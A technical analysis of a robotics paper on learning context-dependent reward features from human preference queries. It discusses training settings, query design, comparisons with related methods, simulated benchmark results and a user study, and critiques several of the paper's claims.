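This makes sense for a function with long flat stretches, such as the stove function. It's riskier for a function that rises gently everywhere, because a person may call two slightly different states equal, and the heavy weight will then flatten a real slope. The heavy weight also makes a tie from a confused person ten times as harmful.

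Forsey-Smerek and colleagues tuned their settings by comparing the learned values with the true ones in one of the three simulated environments, where the robot carries a block. Nobody knows the true values for a real person, so a designer could instead set aside some answers and pick the tie weight that gives the best predictions of them, counting errors on ties and choices separately.

### Training settings

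Each feature gets its own small network with these settings:

| Setting | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Network | Three layers of 32 units, then one output |
| Training method | Adam, with a learning rate of 0.001 |
| Weight decay (a pull on the network's internal weights towards zero) | 0.01 |
| Answers per training step | 32 |
| Passes through all the answers | 500 |

Adam is a standard algorithm for adjusting a network's weights. This network has about 2,900 weights, far more than the 100 answers per feature in the main experiments, so it could easily memorize the answers. The penalty and the weight decay make this less likely but don't rule it out. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues found that training was more stable with LeakyReLU units, which still respond weakly to negative inputs, and with Xavier initialization, a standard way to set the starting weights.

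Training takes little compute. In the user study, a laptop with an Apple M1 chip trained each round's small set of models in about a minute, while the participant took a short break. The simulations didn't need graphics processors either.

The network's raw output can be any positive number. The paper attributes this to a softmax, but the softmax of a single number is always 1. The intended function is presumably softplus, which turns any number into a positive one. Rescaling after training brings the outputs to between 0 and 1. If the raw outputs ran from 1 to 9, a raw output of 7 would become 0.75. The rescaled output for a new state can still fall outside this range, so a designer should probably clip it before using it in a reward.

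### The mismatch in noise

The simulated people answer much more consistently than the learner assumes, because their answers follow the Bradley–Terry formula with a multiplier of 20, while the learner treats the multiplier as unknown and fixes it at 1. If two states have true values of 0.8 and 0.3, the simulated person almost always picks the first, but the learner's formula gives that choice a probability of only 62%.

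The network can make up for this by spreading out its raw outputs. A raw difference of 10 gives the right probability, and rescaling later brings the values back to between 0 and 1. The program should therefore rescale after training. If it limited the outputs to between 0 and 1 during training, the learner could never predict a choice with more than 73% confidence, even between the best and worst states.

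The correction is imperfect. To match the simulated person exactly, a true difference of 0.1 needs a raw difference of 2, and a true difference of 1 needs 20. If the network learned from the second pair alone, the penalty would limit its raw difference to about 6.6, so a tenfold difference would shrink to about threefold. Answers about states in between can restore some of the spacing.

Basu and colleagues' results with a different method are somewhat reassuring about mismatched noise. They fixed how consistently their learner expected people to name the most important feature, then varied how consistently the simulated people did so. With random feature answers, the learner performed as well as it did with ordinary comparisons. Its performance rose gradually as the answers became more consistent, up to the level reached with perfect answers. The wrong assumption slowed learning but didn't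 make the feature answers harmful.

### Asking people for their reasons

Well before calibrated features, researchers were looking for ways to get more than one bit from each comparison. Basu and colleagues did this by asking people which feature was most responsible for their preference. In their model, people tend to name the feature with the largest weighted difference between the two options. Ten people taught a simulated car with this method and with ordinary comparisons, answering 20 questions of each type. When they compared the resulting driving styles, they chose the one learned with feature questions 74% of the time.

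The question could also reveal a context effect. For paths A and B, the original person would name laptop distance when the stove is off and stove distance when it is at full heat. But the person who gives laptop distance more weight would name laptop distance both times, so the answer depends on priorities as well as saliency.

Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, went further and asked for a preference on every feature. In their main task, people compare mushrooms that vary in six features, such as colour, smell and weight. They say which mushroom they prefer overall and on each feature, and describe in words what mattered to the decision. Training gives equal weight to the loss on overall answers and the loss on feature answers.

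Their feature questions had no tie answer, so the learner had to infer from people's descriptions which features were irrelevant. If a person mentions only colour and smell, it treats the other four features as irrelevant to that choice. It then makes extra training pairs by swapping those four features between the two mushrooms and keeping the same preference. In simulations, the combined method learned accurate rewards from fewer examples than learning from overall comparisons alone, especially when only one or a few features mattered.

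A contextual feature query collects less information per question. Its three possible answers carry at most 1.6 bits, while seven two-way answers about a pair of mushrooms can carry up to seven bits. The advantage of the contextual query is that every answer helps train the same function, and that this function can depend on context.

The swapping method would need changes before it could handle context. Peng and colleagues assume that each feature contributes to the reward separately. Suppose a person compares these two states, with the original weights of 1 for the stove and 0.5 for the laptop:

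| | Stove heat | Stove distance | Laptop distance | True reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State 1 | Off | 0 | 0.9 | 1.45 |
| State 2 | Full | 1 | 0.3 | 1.15 |

The person prefers state 1 and mentions only laptop distance, because the hand is safe from the stove in both states. If the learner treated heat as irrelevant and swapped it, state 1 would have the hand directly over a burner at full heat. The true rewards would become 0.45 and 1.15, but the learner would still record a preference for state 1, which would teach the robot to reach over a hot stove. A designer could avoid this error by never swapping context elements, but would then have to identify them in advance. Even then, if the learner swapped stove distance alone, the recorded preference would be right only by luck, because the hand would be at the maximum distance from the cold burner in state 1 and directly over the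 hot one in state 2.

Peng and colleagues also measured effort, dividing 36 people into three groups who each answered 30 questions. Those who compared every feature found the task harder and took longer than those who gave only overall preferences. The third group, who also described what mattered, showed no significant increase in difficulty or time, even though they had the most to do. With 12 people per group, this may be chance. All three groups applied reward functions that the researchers had given them, which is probably easier than working out their own preferences about a robot near a stove.

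In more recent work, *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang et al. (2026) train a reward on people's preferences and the reasons they give in their own words. They report up to 1.5 times the reward accuracy of earlier methods when the test conditions differ from training. From a reason such as "the burner was still on", the robot could learn directly which context element matters, whereas with contextual feature queries the network has to infer this from the pattern of answers.

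## Choosing questions that cover the contexts that matter

A contextual feature query teaches the robot only about the contexts it shows, and Forsey-Smerek and colleagues chose the states in their queries at random. In the features taught by simulated people, distance from the stove still mattered when the stove was off, and distance from the laptop still mattered when the cup was empty. When the cup was full, the laptop feature had low values almost everywhere, although it should have had high values at the far edge of the workspace.

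### Why random questions miss the cold stove

Stove heat is drawn at random, so the training data contain practically no stove that is exactly off. Nearly cold stoves don't show how the simulated people treat a stove that is off, because their formula jumps at zero heat. The laptop formula has the same jump between an empty cup and one with a single drop in it.

More random questions wouldn't help. Even with a million, the network would learn that distance from the burner matters at every heat, however low. That is correct for every state in its training data, but wrong when the heat is zero. The network is also a continuous function, so it can only approximate a jump with a very steep slope between zero and the lowest heat in the data.

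The full cup is a rarer case of the same problem. The true value of its distance from the laptop stays at 0 until the last 13% of the range, then rises. If fullness and distance are both spread evenly, only about 3 of the 200 states in 100 random questions have a cup more than 90% full and a hand in that last 13%. Most questions about two very full cups are ties at 0, and the tenfold weight on ties probably flattened the feature further. The collapsed feature is accurate for most positions, but it doesn't make the robot prefer the few safe ones.

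The usual test can't reveal the cold-stove fault. The held-out states come from the same random draw, so reward accuracy can be high even if the feature is wrong for every stove that is off. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues found the fault by plotting the learned values at fixed heats, including exactly zero. It would matter a lot in a home, since most stoves are off for most of the day.

They didn't see these failures in their user study, which used eight stove heats and four levels of utensil sharpness, each evenly spaced from 0 to 1. If each heat was equally likely, about 23 of the 100 questions would have shown at least one stove that was off. The network could also change its output anywhere between zero and the next heat, one seventh of full heat.

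The failure comes partly from the formula. Many people would treat a barely warm burner almost like a cold one, and their answers about low heats would then help the network at zero heat. But some people do care whether a stove is on at all, so a designer can't count on this. As a simple precaution, the designer can add a yes-or-no entry to the state for whether the knob is on, so that the network doesn't have to find a jump in the heat reading.

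### A plan for 100 questions

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues suggest active learning, data augmentation and collecting dense data within single important contexts, but didn't test any of these. For stove distance, a designer who can ask 100 questions could proceed as follows, though the numbers are guesses.

1. List the exact extremes of each context element that might matter, such as a stove that is off and one at full heat.
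2. Ask 10 questions with the stove off in both states and the hand in different positions, including some pairs that are far apart.
3. Choose the context in which mistakes cost most, here full heat, and ask 30 questions that change only the hand's position.
4. Ask 20 questions that keep the hand in one place and change only the heat.
5. Draw the remaining 40 pairs at random.
6. Set aside a few answers from steps 2 to 4 for testing.

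Questions that change only the position show whether distance matters at a given heat, but not how the values at different heats compare, which step 4 is meant to show. For example, if a person prefers the cold stove when the hand is over the burner, but calls the states equal when the hand is at the maximum distance, then heat lowers the value near the burner and doesn't change the value at the maximum distance.

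The random pairs are still necessary. The network receives all 23 numbers in the state and has to learn that the hand's height and orientation don't affect stove distance. If every question held height and orientation fixed, the answers would contain no evidence about their effect.

Choosing random positions in step 3 wastes many questions. At full heat the stove value is 0 up to a distance of 0.73, so more than half of random pairs tie. Searching for the point where the value starts to rise is more efficient. The designer can compare a hand over the burner with one at distance 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.625. Someone who answers without error would say "equal", choose the farther hand, and say "equal" again, which places the point between 0.625 and 0.75. Real people will be unsure near that point, so the designer should repeat the last question or two.

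For the cold stove, one general question could replace many specific ones. If a person says that distance never matters when the stove is off, the designer can augment the data with hundreds of artificial ties between random positions around a cold burner. The designer should still ask, because one participant in the user study wanted the robot to avoid the space directly above the stove even when it was off.

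A designer who adds many ties, real or artificial, should lower the tenfold weight on them and use the answers from step 6 to check the new weight.

### How far to favour rare contexts

Choosing contexts deliberately raises the question of how many questions a rare one deserves. Shahverdikondori, Etesami and Kiyavash (2026), in *Active Context Selection Improves Simple Regret in Contextual Bandits*, answer this for a simpler problem. A learner tries actions in several contexts, observes noisy rewards, and finally recommends one action for each context. Its loss in each context counts in proportion to how often that context occurs. The loss from a context shrinks with the square root of the number of samples there, so the quantity to minimize is

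sum over contexts of pⱼ / √qⱼ

where pⱼ is how often context j occurs and qⱼ is its share of the samples. The minimum has each qⱼ proportional to pⱼ to the power ⅔, which gives rare contexts more than their natural share.

If the stove is hot in 5% of decisions, the rule gives hot stoves about 12% of the questions. This lowers the sum by only 3% compared with sampling contexts as they occur. But the formula treats mistakes in all contexts as equally serious. If mistakes near a hot stove are ten times as serious, multiplying that context's pⱼ by 10 raises its share to 39% and makes the sum 37% lower than it would be if contexts were sampled as they occur. Deliberate sampling is therefore most useful when the rare context is also dangerous.

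Shahverdikondori and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, adjusting the shares as results come in improves the loss by at most a constant factor, which gives some support to a fixed plan like the one above. The exact exponent probably doesn't carry over to calibrated features, because their model learns each context separately, while an answer about a stove at 80% heat also helps predict the answer for one at 90%. The choice of contexts can still matter when they share information. *Active Learning for Stochastic Contextual Linear Bandits* (2026) studies contexts that share one linear reward formula, and gives a hard case where choosing the contexts reduces a measure of the data needed by a factor proportional to the number of dimensions.

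### Feature traces

A person can also supply dense data in one context by moving the robot. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert et al., 2021) introduced the *feature trace*, in which a person guides the robot from a state where a feature is strong to one where it is weak, without reversing direction. To teach closeness to a laptop, the person starts with the robot's hand above the laptop and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable.

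Every earlier state on a trace should have a higher feature value than every later one, so the learner can turn each pair of states into a comparison. Traces in the robot experiments averaged 39 states, which gives 741 ordered pairs per trace and more than 7,000 for ten traces. The learner also assumes that all traces start at about the same high value and end at about the same low one, so it adds ties between the start states and between the end states. It then trains a network with the Bradley–Terry model, much as for contextual feature queries.

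The number of pairs overstates how much information they contain, since the order of neighbouring states already implies the rest. Even so, ten traces per feature were enough to teach fairly accurate features. Bobu and colleagues had 12 people, all with technical backgrounds, drag a simulated arm to teach three features: height above the table, closeness to a laptop, and closeness to a person, with more space in front of the person than at the sides. The learned features had errors much closer to those of expert-taught features than to those of untrained networks.

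A calibrated stove feature could use one set of traces for each of several heats. With the burner at full heat, the person would start with the hand far away, where the calibrated value is high, and bring it in towards the stove. The method would need two changes:

- The ties between starting points and between end points should apply only within one heat. Otherwise the learner would treat a hand over a cold burner as equal to a hand over a hot one.
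- The person needs a way to mark flat stretches. Between 0.73 and the burner, the value at full heat is 0 throughout, but an ordinary trace would tell the learner that it keeps falling. With the stove off, the whole trace is flat.

The person could also make a trace through context by holding the hand still and turning up the heat, which would give dense versions of the heat-only questions in step 4. But the jump between off and barely on is hard to teach with a trace, and Bobu and colleagues expect people to find discontinuous features cumbersome to teach.

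Their networks were also hard to train on large states. Including both positions and orientations was surprisingly difficult because the two were correlated in the data, so the reported results are for networks that received only one or the other. A calibrated feature receives both, plus the context, so traces would need to vary the hand's height and angle as well as its direction of approach.

### Finding what demonstrations failed to teach

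The methods so far rely on the designer to decide which gaps matter. In two 2026 papers, Merker, Walker and Bobu let the robot find some of these gaps. In the earlier paper, *Robots That Know What to Ask*, the robot starts by measuring how much each feature varies across a person's demonstrations. If the person always kept the cup about the same distance from the laptop, they were probably paying attention to that distance. If the distance varied widely, either they didn't care about it or they were busy with something else.

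Some features vary more than others even when people attend to them, so Merker and colleagues first simulate robots with many different rewards and record each feature's variance when the reward includes it and when it doesn't. They use these expected variances to calculate how well each possible set of neglected features explains the variances in the real demonstrations. A language model removes features irrelevant to the task, such as distance to an apple. The robot then picks the most probable set and asks for new demonstrations with a message such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop".

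The learner also relies on the original demonstrations mainly for the features people attended to, and on the new ones mainly for the features in the message.

In simulation, this recovered the reward faster than asking about randomly chosen features. In a user study, twelve people guided a real robot arm after one of three prompts: a plain request, a display of the robot's current behaviour, or a message naming the neglected feature. Only the message improved the reward on average, by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the other two prompts made it slightly worse. Without the special weighting, demonstrations given after the message also made the reward worse, by 0.017. When the weighting was applied to all three groups, the differences between them were no longer significant. The benefit may therefore have come less from better demonstrations than from knowing what people were attending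 to, which justified the weighting.

### Informed priors and explained questions

The later paper, *Asking Smarter Questions*, replaces the extra demonstrations with reward queries about whole movements. The robot keeps a probability distribution over possible reward weights and chooses each question by *information gain*, which is how much the answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about the weights.

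Suppose the robot considers two sets of weights equally likely. Under the first, a person would choose path A 90% of the time, and under the second only 10% of the time. The person's answer then provides about 0.53 bits of information on average about which set is correct, out of a possible 1. If both sets predict A with 90% probability, the answer provides none. It also provides none if both predict A with 50% probability, even though the robot can't guess the answer. The best questions are those for which plausible sets of weights predict different answers with high probability.

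This works badly if the robot starts out confident about the wrong thing. Someone who forgot about the laptop while demonstrating may leave the robot fairly sure that laptop distance has little weight, and the first few questions then go towards undoing that belief. Merker and colleagues correct it in advance with an *informed prior*. They summarize what the demonstrations taught as a normal distribution over the weights, and then edit it:

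| Feature | Starting belief about its weight |
| --- | --- |
| Well taught | Keep what the demonstrations showed |
| Poorly taught | Any value is equally plausible, within the overall limit on the weights |
| Irrelevant | Close to zero, more firmly if the language model is more certain |

Most of the remaining uncertainty is now about the poorly taught features, so a robot that chooses questions by information gain will automatically ask about them. If it also names these features in a message with each question, it treats the answer as evidence about them alone.

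The simulations covered 20 combinations of scene and poorly taught features. The score was the true reward of the 20 movements that the learned reward ranked highest, rescaled by the range of available rewards. The informed prior did 13.0% better on average after five questions, and 11.3% better after ten, than ordinary information-gain questions that started from the unedited belief. The largest gain, 30.8%, came after four questions in a stove scene where the demonstrations had neglected both distance to the person and the direction of the utensil. When the robot flagged a well-taught feature as poorly taught, it discarded good information and started at a disadvantage.

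In the user study, the informed prior significantly improved the reward, by about as much as the message did. Using both helped more than the sum of their separate effects. But the robot received the correct list of poorly taught features, so the study didn't test whether it could find them itself. People reported much less physical effort than those who had guided the arm in the earlier study, but overall workload did not differ significantly.

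A test with a real robot arm carrying a knife near a cat showed that choosing good questions still depends on which candidate movements are available. After ten questions, the informed prior produced paths that kept clear of both the cat and the stove. The ordinary method took the knife closer to whichever of the two the demonstrations had neglected. Merker and colleagues explain that few of their candidate movements avoided both, so few questions could teach the balance between them. The cold stove is an extreme case of this problem, because no selection rule can pick a state that isn't among the candidates.

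The candidates must also include bad behaviour, such as a hand directly over a hot burner, because people who see only acceptable movements have nothing to reject. Merker and colleagues therefore showed their questions in simulation, since showing arbitrary movements on a real arm is unsafe.

### Extending the method to calibrated features

Both papers assume a linear reward with fixed weights on the base features. Under this assumption, a robot that chooses questions by information gain has no reason to ask about a cold stove. Turning the stove off leaves every base feature unchanged, so the robot predicts the same answers as it would for a hot stove and expects to learn the same amount.

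*CRED* has the same limitation, although it searches over scenes as well as movements. For a given scene, it samples sets of weights from its current belief, plans the best movement for each set, and finds the most informative pair of movements. An outer search looks for the scene whose best pair is most informative. In its tests, the scenes differed in object positions, terrain type or wind strength. A kitchen version could add stove heat to the search, but heat would affect the choice of question only if the robot's model included an effect of heat on people's answers.

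The robot would therefore need to represent uncertainty about the calibrated features themselves. A practical way to do this is to train perhaps ten small networks on the same answers from different random starting points and treat their disagreement as uncertainty. Bobu and colleagues propose this method for choosing where new traces should start. The information-gain calculation would also have to include the answer "equal", which requires a model that gives ties a probability, such as the Davidson model.

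The robot would also have to judge how well each feature has been taught in each range of contexts, because a person can teach stove distance well at full heat and not at all at low heat. It could compare how much stove distance varies across demonstrations with the stove hot and with it off. Consistent distances when the stove is hot and scattered ones when it is off would suggest that the importance of distance depends on heat. Scattered distances at full heat would be a better reason to ask the person about that feature. With ten demonstrations split between two heats, though, each variance estimate would be very rough.

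The message could then name the context as well as the feature, for example "I'm unsure how much distance from the stove matters when the burner is off". This might help people focus, but it might also suggest that distance should matter, so the designer should test the wording.

Even with these changes, the robot could fail to ask about a cold stove. If all ten networks learned from random heats just above zero, they would extend the same pattern to zero and produce similar wrong values. The robot would then measure little uncertainty there and choose other questions. The designer should therefore keep the questions about exact extremes from step 2, regardless of which questions the selection rule picks.

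## Learning the reward on top, and results with simulated people

With calibrated features, a robot can score a state on the stove feature and on the laptop feature, but it can't yet weigh one score against the other. It learns to do this in a second stage, in which Forsey-Smerek and colleagues freeze the feature networks and ask a few reward queries. The learner then uses the Bradley–Terry model to fit one weight per feature to the answers.

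The options A, B, C and D from earlier show how the answers narrow down the weights.

| Question | Answer | What it implies about the laptop weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A or B, stove off | A | Above zero |
| A or B, full heat | B | Below 1.02 times the stove weight |
| C or D, full heat | C | Above 0.43 times the stove weight |

After three answers, the laptop weight must be between 0.43 and 1.02 times the stove weight. The true ratio is 0.5. In a household where the true ratio is 1.2, only the second answer would change, and the laptop weight would have to be more than 1.02 times the stove weight. The stove function is the same in both households.

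### Why freezing helps

Freezing the features gave higher accuracy than letting them change, especially with few reward queries, probably partly because the learner has fewer numbers to fit. With three frozen features, it fits three weights. If it could also change the networks, it would have to fit nearly 9,000 numbers from five answers, and it could match all five by changing what "stove distance" means. Unfreezing would also let the stove term absorb part of the laptop term's value, or the reverse, which the feature questions were meant to prevent. The drawback of freezing is that no number of reward queries can correct a badly taught feature.

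The earlier paper *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* also learned features before the reward, but without accounting for context. Its method needed less data than a network that learned the whole reward at once.

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues also discard ties at this stage and ask another question instead, which improved results only for their method. "Five reward queries" therefore means five actual choices. This usually adds few questions, because on average about 96% of random test pairs were not ties. In the worst case, only 39% of pairs were not ties, so five choices would take about 13 questions. Most of the cases with many ties came from a person who cared about only one feature.

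The robot keeps its calibrated features when priorities change, and it should also be able to add a new feature without retraining the old ones. However, the experiments reuse features only within one task. All three tasks include the same stove feature, so the experiments could have tested whether it transfers between them.

### The three simulated tasks

Each task has a robot arm above a table, three features and two context elements.

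| Task | Features | Context elements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted block | Height above table, stove distance, laptop distance | Block weight, stove heat |
| Cup | Cup angle, stove distance, laptop distance | Cup fullness, stove heat |
| Utensil | Pointing at the person, stove distance, distance to the person | Utensil sharpness, stove heat |

For each task, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues generated 10,000 states, each described by the 23 numbers listed earlier. For each state, they placed the hand at a random reachable point, found joint angles that avoided collisions, and drew the two context elements at random. They trained on 80% of the states and tested on the other 20%, and repeated everything with six random seeds, each with its own split.

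The simulated people's rewards are weighted sums of the true calibrated features. Each weight is −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, which gives 125 possible rewards per task. Ten of these were held out for testing. A negative weight means the person prefers states with a low value on that feature, and 98 of the 125 rewards have at least one negative weight. This is a reasonable test of whether the learner can fit weights, but some of the rewards are unrealistic, such as those that favor keeping the robot near a hot burner.

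The baselines use multi-task learning. Each network produces a shared representation of seven numbers per state, and during pretraining each training reward has its own linear weights on those numbers. One version, SinglePref, trains on a single reward that weights all three features equally. The others, JointPref, train on 10, 25 or 50 rewards. To learn a held-out reward, the baselines train a small new network on top of the shared representation, and in the main results they also keep adjusting that representation.

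Every method gets 100 pretraining answers in the first experiment, where context affects only one feature, and 300 in the second, where it affects all three. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues chose 100 answers per feature because the calibrated features had mostly stopped improving by then. Their method uses these answers for contextual feature queries, while the baselines use them for reward queries answered according to the training rewards. The baselines that train on more rewards therefore have very little data for each one. With 100 answers, JointPref gets ten per reward when it trains on 10 rewards, but only two when it trains on 50.

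### Accuracy after five and ten reward queries

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues measure reward accuracy on 1,000 random test pairs, leaving out ties. Guessing would score 0.5. The baseline figures below are for the multi-task version that did best in each case, with its representation either frozen or unfrozen, which favours the baselines.

| Task and affected feature | Calibrated, 5 queries | Best baseline, 5 queries | Calibrated, 10 queries | Best baseline, 10 queries |
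| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Block: stove distance | 0.802 | 0.653 | 0.841 | 0.698 |
| Block: table distance | 0.804 | 0.663 | 0.844 | 0.697 |
| Block: laptop distance | 0.794 | 0.665 | 0.828 | 0.705 |
| Block: all three | 0.808 | 0.742 | 0.848 | 0.773 |
| Cup: stove distance | 0.747 | 0.653 | 0.813 | 0.692 |
| Cup: cup angle | 0.763 | 0.660 | 0.835 | 0.688 |
| Cup: laptop distance | 0.814 | 0.690 | 0.840 | 0.731 |
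| Cup: all three | 0.807 | 0.714 | 0.824 | 0.726 |
| Utensil: stove distance | 0.855 | 0.733 | 0.867 | 0.783 |
| Utensil: distance to person | 0.827 | 0.691 | 0.853 | 0.762 |
| Utensil: pointing at person | 0.802 | 0.743 | 0.825 | 0.772 |
| Utensil: all three | 0.793 | 0.754 | 0.823 | 0.775 |

Calibrated features did better in every row. The largest gap is for the stove feature in the block task after five queries, 0.802 against 0.653. The smallest is for the utensil task with all features affected, 0.793 against 0.754. The paper reports these gaps as "percent" improvements of 14.9 and 3.9, but they are percentage points. The largest relative gain is 23%. Even with calibrated features, the reward learned from five queries puts about one pair in five in the wrong order.

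The abstract also says that the method needs a tenth as many preference queries as the baselines to reach the same accuracy. The table supports a weaker claim. In every row, calibrated features with five answers beat the best baseline with ten, so they need less than half as many. The factor of ten has to come from the plotted learning curves, which continue past ten queries. For example, a baseline would have to need around 50 answers to match the accuracy that calibrated features reach after five. The factor presumably varies a lot between tasks, since the gaps do.

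It also leaves out pretraining. If both methods have already used 100 answers, the first new reward takes 105 answers in total instead of 150, or 30% fewer.

These accuracies come from the June 2025 version of the paper. The *Schedule* for HRI 2026, the human–robot interaction conference in Edinburgh, lists a talk on 18 March under the new title, *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features*. Exact figures are worth checking against the conference version before quoting them.

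### How fair is the comparison?

In the first experiment, only the method is given information about which feature depends on context. It uses the other two features unchanged and uses all 100 answers to learn the third. The second experiment removes this advantage, and the average gap after five queries falls from 11.7 points to 6.6. But the baselines also get three times as many pretraining answers in the second experiment, so the fall doesn't show how much the advantage contributed to the gap. The rows where all three features depend on context are the better guide for a designer who doesn't know which features do.

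The simulated people also fit the method's assumptions exactly. Their weights never change with context, their priorities never affect their feature answers, and they all agree on how heat affects stove distance. The results therefore show how fast the method learns if the fixed-preference hypothesis is true, but they are not evidence that it is true. It would be easy to simulate people whose weights shift somewhat as the stove heats up, and measure how large the shift must be before the advantage disappears.

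The comparison also depends on what the baselines receive as input. A calibrated feature starts from a distance the designer has already computed, whereas a network that receives only the 23 numbers has to compute horizontal distance from coordinates before it can learn anything about heat. The appendix gives the layers and outputs of the baseline networks but doesn't specify their inputs. The useful control would be a single network of the form g(φ(s), s) from earlier, which receives both the base features and the state, trained with the same number of answers. The results don't list one separately, so it's hard to say how much of the gap comes from calibration and how much from having good base features.

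Forsey-Smerek and colleagues tuned all the methods on the block task, where the gaps for single features are also largest. They tuned the baselines' pretraining only on the version with 50 rewards, which was rarely among the strongest. But they gave the baselines more flexible networks in the second stage than their own method used. Tuning could explain much of a 4-point gap, though I would not expect it to explain a 15-point one.

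Tuning is unlikely to account for the whole advantage, since calibrated features also won in the two tasks that played no part in it.

The person, stove and laptop stay in the same place in all 10,000 states, so nine of the 23 numbers never change. A feature network can therefore learn the stove's location from the hand's coordinates and ignore the distance it receives. If someone then moved the stove, the network's values could be wrong, although an ordinary linear reward would handle the move. A designer should vary the objects' positions during training.

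### A missing baseline

The reported results don't include the simplest alternative, a context-blind linear reward on the base features. A rough calculation suggests it would do well on this test. The calculation assumes that context affects only the stove feature, that the person weights all three features equally, and that heat and the base features are spread evenly and independently. The best straight-line fit to the true stove function, using distance alone, then captures about 55% of its variation, and the fit for the other two features is exact. If the differences between states are roughly normal, a context-blind reward with the best weights would order about 84% of random pairs correctly. Averaged over all possible rewards, the figure is about 87%.

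Adding a separate heat term would raise the 84% to about 88%, even though the term can't change the robot's choice between two positions at the same heat.

These are ceilings for a learner with plenty of answers. With five or ten, a context-blind reward would score lower because its weights would still be uncertain. Calibrated features have a higher ceiling, but the calculation shows that an accuracy of 0.80 or 0.84 on random pairs is not in itself evidence that a reward has captured the effect of heat. A plain linear reward with no pretraining might also beat the multi-task baselines after five answers. That comparison would be easy to run, and more informative on pairs that share a context.

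### From ranking pairs to planning movements

Even high accuracy on pairs doesn't guarantee good movements. A planner looks for the states with the highest learned reward, so it tends to find states where that reward is mistakenly high. Suppose a learned reward is perfect except in a small patch above the burner, covering 2% of states, which it wrongly scores highest. Only about 4% of random pairs include a state from the patch, so accuracy is still at least 96%, but the planner would send the hand there whenever it could.

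*Causal Confusion And Reward Misidentification In Preference-based Reward Learning* found that, on several standard tasks, rewards learned from preferences had very little test error but produced poor behaviour when an agent optimized them, because they failed in states unlike the training data. Irrelevant features, noisy answers and missing parts of the state could all make this worse. Reward accuracy and the resulting behaviour can also improve by different amounts. Hwang et al., whose method learns from people's reasons, report gains of up to 1.5 times in reward accuracy and up to 2 times in behaviour performance.

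The true reward is known in the simulations, so the designer could test the learned reward directly by fixing the heat, planning a movement with the learned reward, scoring it with the true one, and comparing it with the best movement available. Repeating this with the stove off, barely on and at full heat would also expose the coverage failures described earlier. Reporting the worst of the ten held-out rewards as well as the average would help, because the paper's error bars show variation between random seeds, not between rewards, and a good average could hide poor results for one simulated person.

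### How many rewards before the pretraining pays?

If a person will only ever teach one reward, the pretraining answers count toward the total they must give. Five reward queries on top of 100 feature queries make 105 answers, so the fair comparison is with a network trained on 105 answers about that one reward. SinglePref is close to such a network during its pretraining, when it is tested on the same reward it is learning. As expected, it reached high accuracy faster than the versions that had to learn many rewards at once.

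The break-even point depends on three numbers. Let P be the number of pretraining answers, n the number of reward queries needed per reward with calibrated features, and m the number needed to reach the same accuracy without any pretraining. Teaching K rewards costs P + nK answers with calibrated features and mK without them, so the pretraining pays once

K > P / (m − n)

With n = 10, this gives:

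| Answers per reward without pretraining (m) | One affected feature (P = 100) | Three affected features (P = 300) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | From the 11th reward | From the 31st |
| 50 | From the 3rd | From the 8th |
| 100 | From the 2nd | From the 4th |
| 200 | From the 1st | From the 2nd |

The claimed factor of ten corresponds to m = 100. The baselines in that comparison were already pretrained, and a network trained from scratch would probably need at least as many answers. If so, calibrated features reduce the total number of answers from the second reward when context affects one feature, and from the fourth at the latest when it affects three. But m could be much lower for a simpler model. If the designer already knows that heat multiplies the importance of stove distance, a linear reward with that one extra term might need only 20 or 30 answers.

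The effort is modest in either case. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues expected 100 feature queries to take 8 to 10 minutes in their user study, so teaching three features with 100 queries each would take about half an hour.

Calibrated features are ahead of the multi-task baselines from the first new reward, because both methods use the same number of pretraining answers. This changes if a manufacturer already has thousands of overall preferences from earlier customers, since the baselines could use those without collecting more answers, while someone would still have to answer the feature questions.

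The calculation also assumes that all K rewards can share one set of calibrated features. This holds in the simulations because every simulated person has the same stove function. If real households disagree about how far the hand should stay from a warm burner, each must teach its own features, and K counts only the changes of priority within a single home. A family that never changes its priorities might not save enough effort in teaching rewards to make up for the effort of teaching the features.

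## Checking the learned feature with the person who taught it

In simulation, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues could compare each learned feature with the formula that had produced the answers. A real person may be sure that the robot should stay farther from a hotter stove but have no exact distance in mind for each temperature. Without a formula to compare against, the person who taught the feature has to judge the result.

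Other studies avoid this problem by telling participants what to prefer. In the user study for *CRED*, 25 people compared robot movements after reading instructions, for example that crossing grass may use more energy. The instructions defined a true reward, so the researchers could measure how closely the learned reward matched it. Bobu and colleagues also gave participants features to teach and measured the error against the known functions. These studies show whether people can convey a preference they are given, but not whether a robot can learn what they want in their own kitchen. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to judge robot behaviour, describes human verdicts as the closest to the intended task, but costly to obtain.

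### Twelve people judge their own models

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues ran their user study with 12 people aged 22 to 65, in sessions of 70 to 90 minutes. Each participant practised on 50 questions about a cup's distance from a laptop. They then answered 100 questions about each of two features in the utensil task, the hand's distance from the stove and its distance from the person. Each set of 100 was expected to take 8 to 10 minutes, or about five to six seconds per question.

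After each set, a program trained one model on the participant's first 25 answers, another on the first 50 and a third on all 100. The participant compared these models with the uncalibrated base feature in a viewer that showed 5,000 possible hand positions, using lighter colours for higher feature values. The participant could change the context with a slider and see how the colours shifted as the stove got hotter or the utensil sharper. The models had numbers instead of names, and their order varied between participants.

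Participants rated each model from 1 to 7 on four statements, such as "The robot perceives accurately what my preferences are", for a total between 4 and 28, with 16 as neutral. They also ranked the models from 1 (best) to 4 (worst).

| Answers used in training | None (base feature) | 25 | 50 | 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean rating, both features | 12.3 | 19.4 | 22.3 | 22.7 |
| Mean rating, stove distance | 13.7 | 18.3 | 22.6 | 22.6 |
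| Mean rating, distance to person | 10.9 | 20.5 | 22.0 | 22.8 |
| Mean rank, both features | 3.29 | 2.92 | 2.00 | 1.79 |
| Mean rank, stove distance | 3.08 | 3.08 | 1.83 | 2.00 |
| Mean rank, distance to person | 3.50 | 2.75 | 2.17 | 1.58 |

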